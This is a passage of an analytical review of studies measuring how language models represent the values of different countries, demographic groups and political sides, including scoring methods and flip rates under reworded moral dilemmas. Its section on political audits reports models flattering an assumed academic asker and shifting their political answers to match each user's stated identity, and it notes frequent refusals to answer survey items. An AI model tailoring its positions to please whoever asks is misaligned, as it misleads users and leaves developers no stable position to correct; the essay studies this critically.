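A model that expresses unusual opinions could still describe other people's accurately. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested this ability in 20 models, mostly from the period of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and o1. They prompted each model to recall the main social norms about a behaviour in a named country, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to +1. They averaged five scores for each case and compared these averages with WVS averages for 19 behaviours in 55 countries.

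Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with the survey, at 0.90, followed by GPT-4o at 0.89. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model designed for reasoning, had the lowest at 0.67. The paper also reports scores based on the probabilities models assign to words. It includes these scores for Claude even though Claude's developer doesn't release those probabilities, so the direct ratings are safer evidence.

A model could reach a correlation of 0.90 without capturing any differences between countries. The calculation pools every behaviour in every country, and people find some behaviours much more acceptable than others. Imagine two countries that both rate the acceptability of taking bribes at 1.5 out of 10 and cheating on taxes at 2. One rates divorce at 8 and euthanasia at 7, and the other rates them at 5 and 4. A model that gave both countries the same four ratings, 1.5, 2, 6.5 and 5.5, would reach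 a correlation of 0.90. Its ratings would reflect that people in both countries find bribery less acceptable than divorce, but not how the two countries differ.

Mohammadi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. The models did worst in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. They also disagreed with one another most about homosexuality, abortion and divorce in strongly religious countries, where some models gave permissive scores and others gave restrictive ones.

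Part of the regional difference may come from measuring accuracy with correlation. In a country where people condemn nearly all the behaviours on the list, the averages are close together, so an error of one point is enough to rearrange their order. The same error barely affects the order in a country whose averages range from 2 to 9. A model could therefore be equally accurate in both countries and still have a lower correlation in the first. Measuring the size of the errors avoids this problem.

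### Moral stereotyping

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* measures the size of errors. Aliah Zewail, Atari and two colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. One statement about purity, for example, compares the human body to a temple. The researchers adjusted the results to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

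They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, repeating each question ten times, which produced 103,680 answers. For each country, they combined the six errors into a single distance by adding their squares and taking the square root. If a model rated care half a point too high and purity 1.2 points too low, and got the other four right, the distance would be √(0.25 + 1.44) = 1.3.

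Overall, the models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they care about purity. They also overestimated the moral concern of Westerners, such as Americans, Canadians and Australians, and underestimated that of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. Errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

Several checks gave similar results. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in those languages. The models still underestimated non-Western people's moral concern. In a comparison covering 63 countries, they also made large errors about non-Western populations on a questionnaire based on a different theory, which treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate. The researchers tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro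 as well as OpenAI's models.

Differences in how people answer surveys could explain the finding about overall moral concern. People in some countries tend to agree more readily with survey statements, which raises their scores on all six concerns. A model that didn't account for this would seem to underestimate their morality when its error was about how they fill in questionnaires. This can't so easily explain why the models were too high on care and too low on purity. The participants also answered online, so those in poorer countries may have been more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours. If that made their values more Western, the models' true errors would be larger than the reported ones.

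The researchers asked the models to estimate other people's views, so these errors can't be explained by the models having opinions of their own. In La Nación, the researchers say that they questioned the GPT models in 2024 and that it isn't yet clear whether newer models make the same mistakes. They also say that nobody knows whether the errors carry over from questionnaires to practical tasks, such as helping to write public health messages.

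### Role play and forecasts

In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested four newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They chose 101 WVS questions that make sense outside any one country and compared the models' answers with those of people in 13 countries, including Jordan, Kenya, Russia and the United States. For each country, the models answered in the language used for the interviews there.

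The prompts differed by only a sentence. For Egypt, for example, the user either said "I am from Egypt", asked the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how it thought someone from Egypt would answer. The researchers compared each response with the range of answers people in that country had given, and did the same for the answer the model gave in English when no country was mentioned. They measured the distance between the two on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible.

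| Model | No country named | User's country named | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Three of the four models came closest to people's answers when asked to forecast them. Forecasts were closer than role play in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but in only seven for Claude, for which the wording made almost no difference on average. Gemini's result is less certain because it hedged or refused so often that only 79% of its forecasts could be scored.

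Even the best forecasts removed only about a fifth of the original distance, but this understates what the models have learned. Each model gave one answer per question, while the people in each country gave many, so even a model that had learned the exact percentages would have fallen well short of a perfect match. The prompt also slightly contradicted itself, because every version, including the forecast, ended by telling models to pick the option that best matched *their* view if they were unsure. This may have pulled some forecasts back towards the default.

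Naming the country helped most on questions about religion. GPT-5.4 placed Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average in religiosity, and China, Canada and Britain well below it, as the survey does. The models also improved on questions about gender roles and work. They did much worse on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic than average about science and technology, but they are slightly less optimistic.

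So these models reproduce the contrasts between countries that an educated foreigner would know, but miss those that require closer familiarity. This is hard to distinguish from stereotyping, because "Egyptians are religious" is a stereotype that is also accurate as an average. Questions about trust are a better test because few people outside a country have preconceptions about the answers, and the models often got these questions wrong.

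The gains were largest in Jordan, and small or negative in Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were further from the survey than its own answers were. The figures measure improvement over a model's default answers, so they don't show that the models understand Jordanians better than Americans. A model whose default answers already resemble American opinion has less to gain from being told that the person is American. It can also exaggerate small differences and overshoot.

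Three smaller models built for particular regions did not do better than the large general models. On Arabic questions, forecasts by Jais-2-8B, a model specialised in Arabic, were slightly further from people's answers than the default was, while those of all four general models were closer. Airavata, a Hindi model, about equalled Claude on questions for India but trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini. YandexGPT-5-Lite did reasonably well when it role-played a Russian, but its forecasts of Russians' answers were worse than those of all four large models. Because the regional models are much smaller, the comparison is better evidence about the value of general ability than about whether regional training helps a model of the same size.

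### Are all countries simulated equally well?

Some researchers want to use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. High average accuracy isn't enough for that purpose if the errors fall mainly on certain countries. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (August 2026), Jian, Mou and colleagues measured how evenly accuracy is spread over 59 countries.

The researchers gave models profiles of 2,420 demographic groups, such as people of a particular country, age group and education level, and asked them WVS questions. They used the probabilities that a model assigned to the options instead of a single answer, which avoids the main weakness of Wedgwood and colleagues' scoring. Accuracy was one minus a standard measure of the difference between the model's distribution and the human one.

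They measured inequality by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by their mean. If a model's accuracy is 0.9 in one country, 0.8 in a second and 0.7 in a third, the mean is 0.8 and the inequality index is 0.10. If a developer raises the best score to 0.99 without changing the others, the mean improves to 0.83 but the index worsens to 0.14. A model that is equally inaccurate in every country would get a perfect equality score, so accuracy and equality have to be read together.

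The models simulated people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Adding more information to the prompt often improved both accuracy and equality. Extra training in a particular language helped speakers of that language, but not evenly. Preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality, although using preferences from human raters generally preserved accuracy better than using those from AI raters. Jian and colleagues submitted the study in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026, so it does not cover the latest models.

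This result suggests that the Western advantage doesn't depend on one questionnaire or scoring method. Correlations, errors in averages and comparisons of whole distributions all show a similar pattern. Differences between groups within a country and the reasons for the skew are separate questions.

### Does asking in another language help?

A model answering in Arabic might reflect Arabic speakers' values because it draws on text they wrote, and some evidence supports this. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, in which models matched survey answers from Egypt and the United States better when prompted in each country's dominant language. Jian and colleagues also found that native-language prompts generally improved accuracy, though this depended on the model.

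Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, examined whether language alone is enough. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate 13 behaviours, including divorce, tax cheating and political violence. They used the exact wording of the WVS and its European counterpart in each language and never named a country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. To get a country's score, they weighted each language's average by the share of that country's respondents who had taken the survey in that language. For Canada, the weights are about 77% for English and 23% for French.

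The model's answers varied with the language, but they didn't reproduce the differences between countries. They correlated most strongly with people's answers, and had the smallest errors, in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

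The effect of changing the language depended on the subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's ratings stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries in every language. It condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost without exception, and more strictly than most populations do. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's ratings of it varied widely between languages and were often near the middle of the scale. Changing the language can therefore produce false differences between populations as well as hide real ones.

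The study's design accounts for some of the convergence. Respondents in Argentina and Mexico, and almost all of those in Spain, took the survey in Spanish, so the model's scores for the three countries are nearly identical however much their people differ. English makes up 86% of Kenya's score, so it is closely tied to Britain's. These shared languages would bring some non-WEIRD countries closer to WEIRD ones even if the model reflected each language's speakers perfectly. Language is also a limited guide to a user's country, because a chatbot that sees only a question in Spanish can't tell whether it came from Spain or Mexico.

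With newer models too, changing only the language seems to do little to bring their answers closer to people's. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, switching from English to another language without naming a country left GPT-5.4's distance from people's answers almost unchanged. Gemini moved slightly closer, Claude slightly further away and Qwen further still. When language does change a model's answers, it may not move them towards public opinion. According to Il Post, a study published in *Nature* in May 2026 compared answers in 38 languages and found them more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

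### Opinions, knowledge and newer models

Defenders of models can reasonably reply that much of this evidence consists of default answers, which aren't claims about what other people value. *The Economist*'s map shows models' own stated opinions, and so do Vicario and colleagues' results, since their prompts never asked what anyone else thought. Neither can show that a model would describe Egyptians' values inaccurately if asked.

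GPT-5.4's forecasts support the reply on religion, where its answers changed sharply and mostly correctly when it was asked about someone else. But the reply doesn't apply to *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* or *EvalMORAAL*, which asked about named countries and still found a Western advantage. Jian and colleagues also found a Western advantage when their profiles included the country. On this evidence, the skew is partly in models' default answers and partly in what they have learned.

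It is unclear how much of the second part remains in current models. OpenAI's older models improved steadily on Mohammadi and colleagues' test, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for GPT-4o. But o1-mini, which came later, did worse than GPT-3.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the older Gemini Pro. Wedgwood and colleagues studied newer models than all of these but used a different test and score, so the results can't be compared directly. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

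Even if newer models know every country well, their default answers still matter, because a user who asks whether to report a cousin's tax fraud wants advice and may never mention a country. If the user does mention one, how the model should respond is debatable. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adjust its answers when a user says "I am from Jordan". Doing so might respect the user's culture, or it might attribute the majority's views to a Jordanian who disagrees with them. For a developer who wants to make the learned value concept a system's goal, forecasts show how much the system could know about the people it affects, and the defaults give some indication of whose values it might apply if nobody specified any.

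### Testing the newest models

The best test would use survey results that could not have been in any model's training data. The WVS answers in most of these studies date from 2017 to 2022 and have long been public, so a model may have been trained on a table of them. Researchers could collect models' predictions for a new survey before its results are published, and give older models the same questions to measure progress.

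The prompt should ask for percentages, such as how many out of 100 adults in Morocco would strongly agree, agree, disagree and strongly disagree. Researchers should then report the error for each country in percentage points. Even a perfect forecast of a country's views would differ slightly from the survey result, because a survey reaches only a sample. On a yes-or-no question that divides a country evenly, a random sample of 1,000 people would differ from the whole country by about 1.3 points on average.

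The forecasts also need to be more accurate than simple guesses, such as the world average or the published result for a neighbouring country. If a model's forecasts for Morocco are no more accurate than Algeria's published results, it has learned about the region rather than the country. Interviewers should visit people at home in places where few have internet access. The test should also include plenty of questions about trust and corruption, where foreigners' impressions help least.

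If a current model's error were at most 3 points for both Morocco and Sweden, the remaining Western skew would come from its defaults, which developers can change. If its error were 3 points for Sweden but 15 for Morocco, the model would lack knowledge about Moroccans, and changing its defaults wouldn't fix that.

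## Which groups within a country do models match, and where does the skew come from?

A model could match a country's average opinion perfectly and still resemble its graduates much more than its factory workers. Researchers first measured such differences with American opinion polls and have since tried to identify which stage of training produces them.

### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test made from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave to each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

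Their score depends on how far answers would have to move for the model's distribution to match the group's. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits evenly between the first two. If a model always picks the second, half of the group's answers match the model's and half are one step away, so the average distance is 0.5 steps. Dividing by the three steps between the extremes gives 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.83. A model that always picked "not at all" would score 0.17.

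Each of the 60 groups matched the American public as a whole better than any of the models did. Training on human feedback changed which groups OpenAI's models resembled most. The base model davinci scored 0.80 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.78 with people earning $100,000 or more. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.69 with the lower-income group and 0.71 with the higher-income group. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and less religious people, but AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models.

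The gaps between groups were small compared with the overall decline. Text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci with every income group and every political group, including liberals. One reason is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, making them more uniform than Democrats' answers. Telling models to answer as members of a group usually raised their scores with that group a little, but they still matched some groups better than others.

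The base models' resemblance to poorer and more moderate Americans may be an artefact of how they answer surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave a US census questionnaire to 43 models and found that they favoured options labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to remove this bias, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly spread across the options. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a later study in which base models' answers varied so much with the wording that surveys could not measure their political leanings. This objection applies less to text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from random.

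### Europeans and newer models

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) compared much newer models with 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel who answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The ten commercial models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

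The researchers asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, in English. They kept each model's most common answer and dropped eight questions that some models would not answer. Then they scored how close each model's answers were to each person's, from 0 to 1, and compared the scores across groups defined by 15 social and demographic variables. The table shows some of the differences, averaged over the ten models.

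| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

Scores also rose with education, and people in white-collar occupations scored higher than people in manual ones. Non-religious people were closer to the models than religious people. These differences are consistent but small. On a question with five options, 0.039 is about a fifth of a step and 0.090 is a little under half a step, which is too small to notice in a single answer. People who spent the least time on the internet were closer to the models than average, and so were people who lived in the countryside, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply copy whoever writes most online.

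Wightman and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in individual scores could be explained by a person's country and by 15 other variables. Country alone explained 7.3% for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. This was about as much as the 15 other variables explained together, or more. Country and the other variables combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), so each explains some variation that the other doesn't.

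Differences in social make-up, such as Sweden having more graduates or fewer religious people than Bulgaria, seem to explain little of the variation in scores between countries. Reweighting every country's sample to give it roughly the same make-up hardly shrank the differences. For GPT-5.5, their standard deviation fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

The choice of questions mattered more. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set. The full set also covers political issues such as trust in the United Nations and adoption by gay couples, where a country's politics and media may have more influence.

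A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents people well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The gaps are in the models' own answers, not in their predictions of what Muslims or poorer people would say.

### How beliefs hang together

A model can match a group's answers to every question and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they want a higher fuel tax and whether they want stricter immigration rules, and a model simulates the same 100 people.

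| Opinion | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Want only the fuel tax | 45 | 25 |
| Want only stricter immigration rules | 45 | 25 |
| Want both | 5 | 25 |
| Want neither | 5 | 25 |

Fifty people want each policy in both columns, so a question-by-question comparison would give the model a perfect score. But a politician who relied on the simulation would expect 25 people to welcome a manifesto with both policies, when only five would. A system that pursued what people value could make the same mistake by combining two popular outcomes into a package that almost nobody wants.

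Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested for a version of this failure with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They used the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. If groups that care more about family also tend to respect authority more, simulated groups should show the same link. They simulated the groups in two ways with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. One was persona prompting, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by members of each group.

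OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to people's answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups, but it was worse at reproducing the links between questions. Its pattern of links had a correlation of 0.09 with the human pattern, compared with 0.16 for persona prompting. Noise in the survey can't explain these low correlations, because two random halves of the human answers had a correlation of 0.999 with each other. A larger model might do better, and links between group averages are a coarser test than links between one person's beliefs. Still, a developer who checked only the individual questions would have chosen the method that was worse at preserving the links.

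### The text that models learn from

Companies rarely release their training data, so most research on the causes of the skew uses small open models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia and used language models to classify it by political leaning. In the pretraining collections, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In OLMo's two post-training sets, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 to one, although a smaller share of those documents was political.

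The researchers also compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the stances of the models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pretraining collections' stances correlated almost perfectly with one another (0.96), so a model's stances would probably correlate well even with a collection it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that changing the training text would change a model's stances.

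*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause. Among ten leading reward models, those built on Meta's Llama consistently favoured different values from those built on Google's Gemma. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with the same source and quantity of preference data, and the differences persisted. The differences therefore come from the base models, and probably from their pretraining text. The traditional answers of the model trained on pre-1931 text also suggest this, but Llama and Gemma differ in other ways too.

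The effect of language is harder to isolate. Most post-training data is in English, and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites an experiment in which political training in English carried over to four other languages. People who use a model only in other languages may therefore still get opinions it learned from English examples.

### Examples, raters and written principles

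*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before and after post-training. It used 245 poll questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2's base model was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Every post-training method it examined moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, Jordan and China.

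The same study also found a gap between speakers of different kinds of English. Models read transcripts of a word game and guessed the secret word. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Models that had been about equally inaccurate for all three groups became most accurate for Americans.

The skew may come from the people who rate models' answers. The groups that OpenAI's models moved towards in OpinionQA resemble the raters described in a 2022 OpenAI paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. However, Santurkar and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a link, because OpenAI has not said who rated answers for its commercial models. Some evidence also suggests that a skew can appear without human raters. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied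 were trained on GPT-4's rankings instead of people's, and they also moved towards American opinion, though GPT-4 may have passed on the preferences of its own raters.

Raters' preferences don't always reach the final model. The reward model used to train the chatbot Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2023 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.85), but Starling's own ranking stayed close to its base model's. The researchers think this is because questions about the merits of countries seldom came up in Starling's preference training.

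Bhatia and colleagues provide stronger evidence about causes because they controlled the training. The stances their models picked up in supervised fine-tuning matched those in the example answers. Among the relevant examples they sampled, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. They also used three algorithms to train a Llama model on the same pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer always supported immigration. The probability that the model supported immigration rose by 0.53 with one algorithm and by 0.15 with another. It did not change with PPO, the algorithm developers traditionally use for RLHF, probably because PPO penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point.

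These experiments show that example answers can set a model's stances and that preference data can shift them under some algorithms. Liu and colleagues found that training exaggerates the majority view among raters, so even a small imbalance among them can matter. The claim that particular raters caused the skew in any commercial model is still an inference. If the example answers caused most of the skew, recruiting a more representative pool of raters would change it less than one might hope.

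The effect of developers' written principles is also an inference. Principles probably influence when a model declines to answer. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for DeepSeek V4. A principle against discrimination could also lead a model to support equal rights for gay couples, which would put it further from religious conservatives. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gay rights and gender equality may account for part of the religious gap. But a model could learn the same answers from its pretraining text or from examples. Isolating the effect of principles would require training copies of one model identically except for the written principles, which none of these studies did.

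### Is a left-leaning model a faulty one?

Most questionnaires place chatbots to the left of centre. One explanation is that training a model to be accurate makes it lean left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training reward models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements, with the few political ones removed. The reward models scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset.

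Accuracy could explain some of this, since the lean was strong on climate change, where scientific findings favour one side. But it was also strong on labour unions, and scientific facts can't settle how much power unions should have. On taxes and the death penalty, the lean was weak or reversed. The reward models were built on Pythia, whose pretraining text contained about 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, so the lean may have existed before they learned any of the facts. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

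Another explanation is that the questionnaires create the lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (April 2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pew questions chosen by OpinionQA's criteria. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

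The models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic when asked who was likely to be asking them such questions. They were then asked which answer that person wanted, and chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean comes from models tailoring their answers to please an academic they assume is asking.

The models clearly adjust to what they are told about the user, but the imagined academic probably explains little of the lean. When the researchers described the person asking as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers moved less than a tenth as far as they did with the Republican label. A user who reveals nothing about their politics would therefore probably get left-leaning answers too. For anyone who hopes to use a model's values as a goal, the flattery is a bigger problem than the lean, because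 developers can measure and correct a fixed lean, but a model that adopts each user's politics has no single position to correct.

Question format can introduce other errors. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice ones because models may tend to agree with any statement they see. That tendency doesn't explain the results of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that many studies use. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, 36 of its statements are right-wing and 20 are left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would appear right-wing.

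Models may also answer differently when they vote on a specific law than when they fill in a policy questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with left-wing parties. But when leading models from eight companies voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the official summaries, most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48, rejecting both progressive and conservative proposals.

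The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so models could have seen many of the results in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of all referendums and 92.3% of close ones, which suggests it was recalling results more than judging the proposals. If centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that recalled the results would look centrist whatever its own leaning. The contrast between the questionnaire and the referendums is therefore not yet good evidence that the lean disappears in practice.

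Whether the lean is a defect depends on the question and on the model's purpose. The European survey asks both whether humans cause climate change and whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt. A model that answers that humans affect the climate gets a lower score with people who deny it, but changing its answer would make it wrong. No such fact settles the adoption question, so any answer favors one side. That may be acceptable in a company's chatbot, whose makers can defend their choice, but it would be a serious flaw in a system meant to represent everyone.

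### Separating the explanations

Researchers could separate the causes by training many copies of one small model and changing one thing at a time: the political balance of the pretraining text, the people who write the example answers, the people who rank answers, or the constitution. Small models might not behave like large ones, but developers could repeat the post-training experiments on their own base models, which outsiders can't obtain. They could also include current systems, since the newest models in the studies above are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

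Researchers should test the copies on factual and moral questions separately. If the lean came from accuracy, it would appear on questions about the causes of climate change and fade on questions about adoption or tax rates, regardless of who had ranked the answers. If it came from principles about avoiding harm, it would change with the constitution. To measure how much of the lean comes from the questionnaire, researchers could have people with varied politics hold ordinary conversations with the models. They could also ask the models how they would vote in referendums held after training ended.

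Each copy should also forecast how graduates, Muslims and unemployed people would answer, including how many people in each group hold both of two given opinions. Suppose one copy learned from graduates' example answers and another from those of people who left school early. If the two copies expressed different opinions but forecast every group's answers equally well, the choice of examples would have changed the values the model expressed but not what it knew about people. If the first copy's forecasts for early school-leavers were worse than the second copy's, the training would have damaged its concept of what they value.

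## Do the judgments hold when the question is reworded?

Most of the results so far come from asking models a question in only one form. If a different form would have changed the answers, then scores for moral judgment and maps of models' values partly reflect how the questions were asked. Researchers measure this with a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes when the wording or format changes. A high flip rate could mean, as some critics argue, that a model has no settled concept to score. It could also mean that the change was relevant to the verdict.

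### Which changes should matter?

Suppose a man asks a language model whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding for work. Correcting his spelling, or listing "no" before "yes" among the possible answers, adds no information about what he did, so if the verdict changes, the model has made a mistake. But if he adds that his employer would have fired him for going, the verdict probably should change. It is harder to say whether the verdict should change when the story is retold in the third person. The events are the same, but a man who asks "was I wrong?" shows some doubt, and a careful listener might suspect that he has left out his sister's side.

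Models change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that they could not uphold earlier findings about models' moral judgments. Translation should also make little difference, but in Barmettler's study of Swiss political questions, consistency across languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's result suggests that this kind of error isn't inevitable.

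### Flip rates and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas posted between January and March 2025 on the Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark that the weather was unusually warm. Six added a persuasive cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The other two changed the point of view. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

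GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten dilemmas. Each judgment assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or called for more information.

Some verdicts would flip even if the wording stayed the same, because models generate text partly at random. To measure this, the researchers gave each model every original dilemma three times. GPT-4.1's verdict varied across the three runs for 3.9% of dilemmas, and DeepSeek's for 13.4%. Only a flip rate above this baseline is evidence that the rewriting had an effect.

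| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Flips expected by chance | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | New point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1–3% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2–4% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3–7% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4–9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare this with how often the models disagreed with themselves across three runs (4–13%) and conclude that most of these flips are noise. That comparison overstates the noise, because a disagreement among any of the three runs counts as self-disagreement, whereas a flip means that one new run differs from the majority of the original three. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a dilemma 95% of the time and one other verdict otherwise. Three runs will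 disagree about 14% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only about 6% of the time. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the chance flip rate is one-third to two-thirds of the three-run figure, and the table's "expected by chance" column is calculated on that basis.

By this standard, surface edits had no clear effect on DeepSeek but changed about 5% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. A few of those changes may be defensible. For example, one edit to a dispute about body image removed a sentence giving the narrator's height and weight. But adding an irrelevant detail flipped 8.1% of verdicts, slightly more than removing a sentence did.

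Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than chance would. The researchers infer that models treat the narrative perspective as morally informative. But the narrator can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two rewrites kept the first person and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The first-person rewrite mainly replaced the forum's jargon, so that the story ended with "Am I at fault?" Perhaps a model that recognises the forum's style predicts what its members would say, and otherwise answers as a general assistant. If so, the rewriting changes whose judgment the model gives, which would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to extract a single concept of human values.

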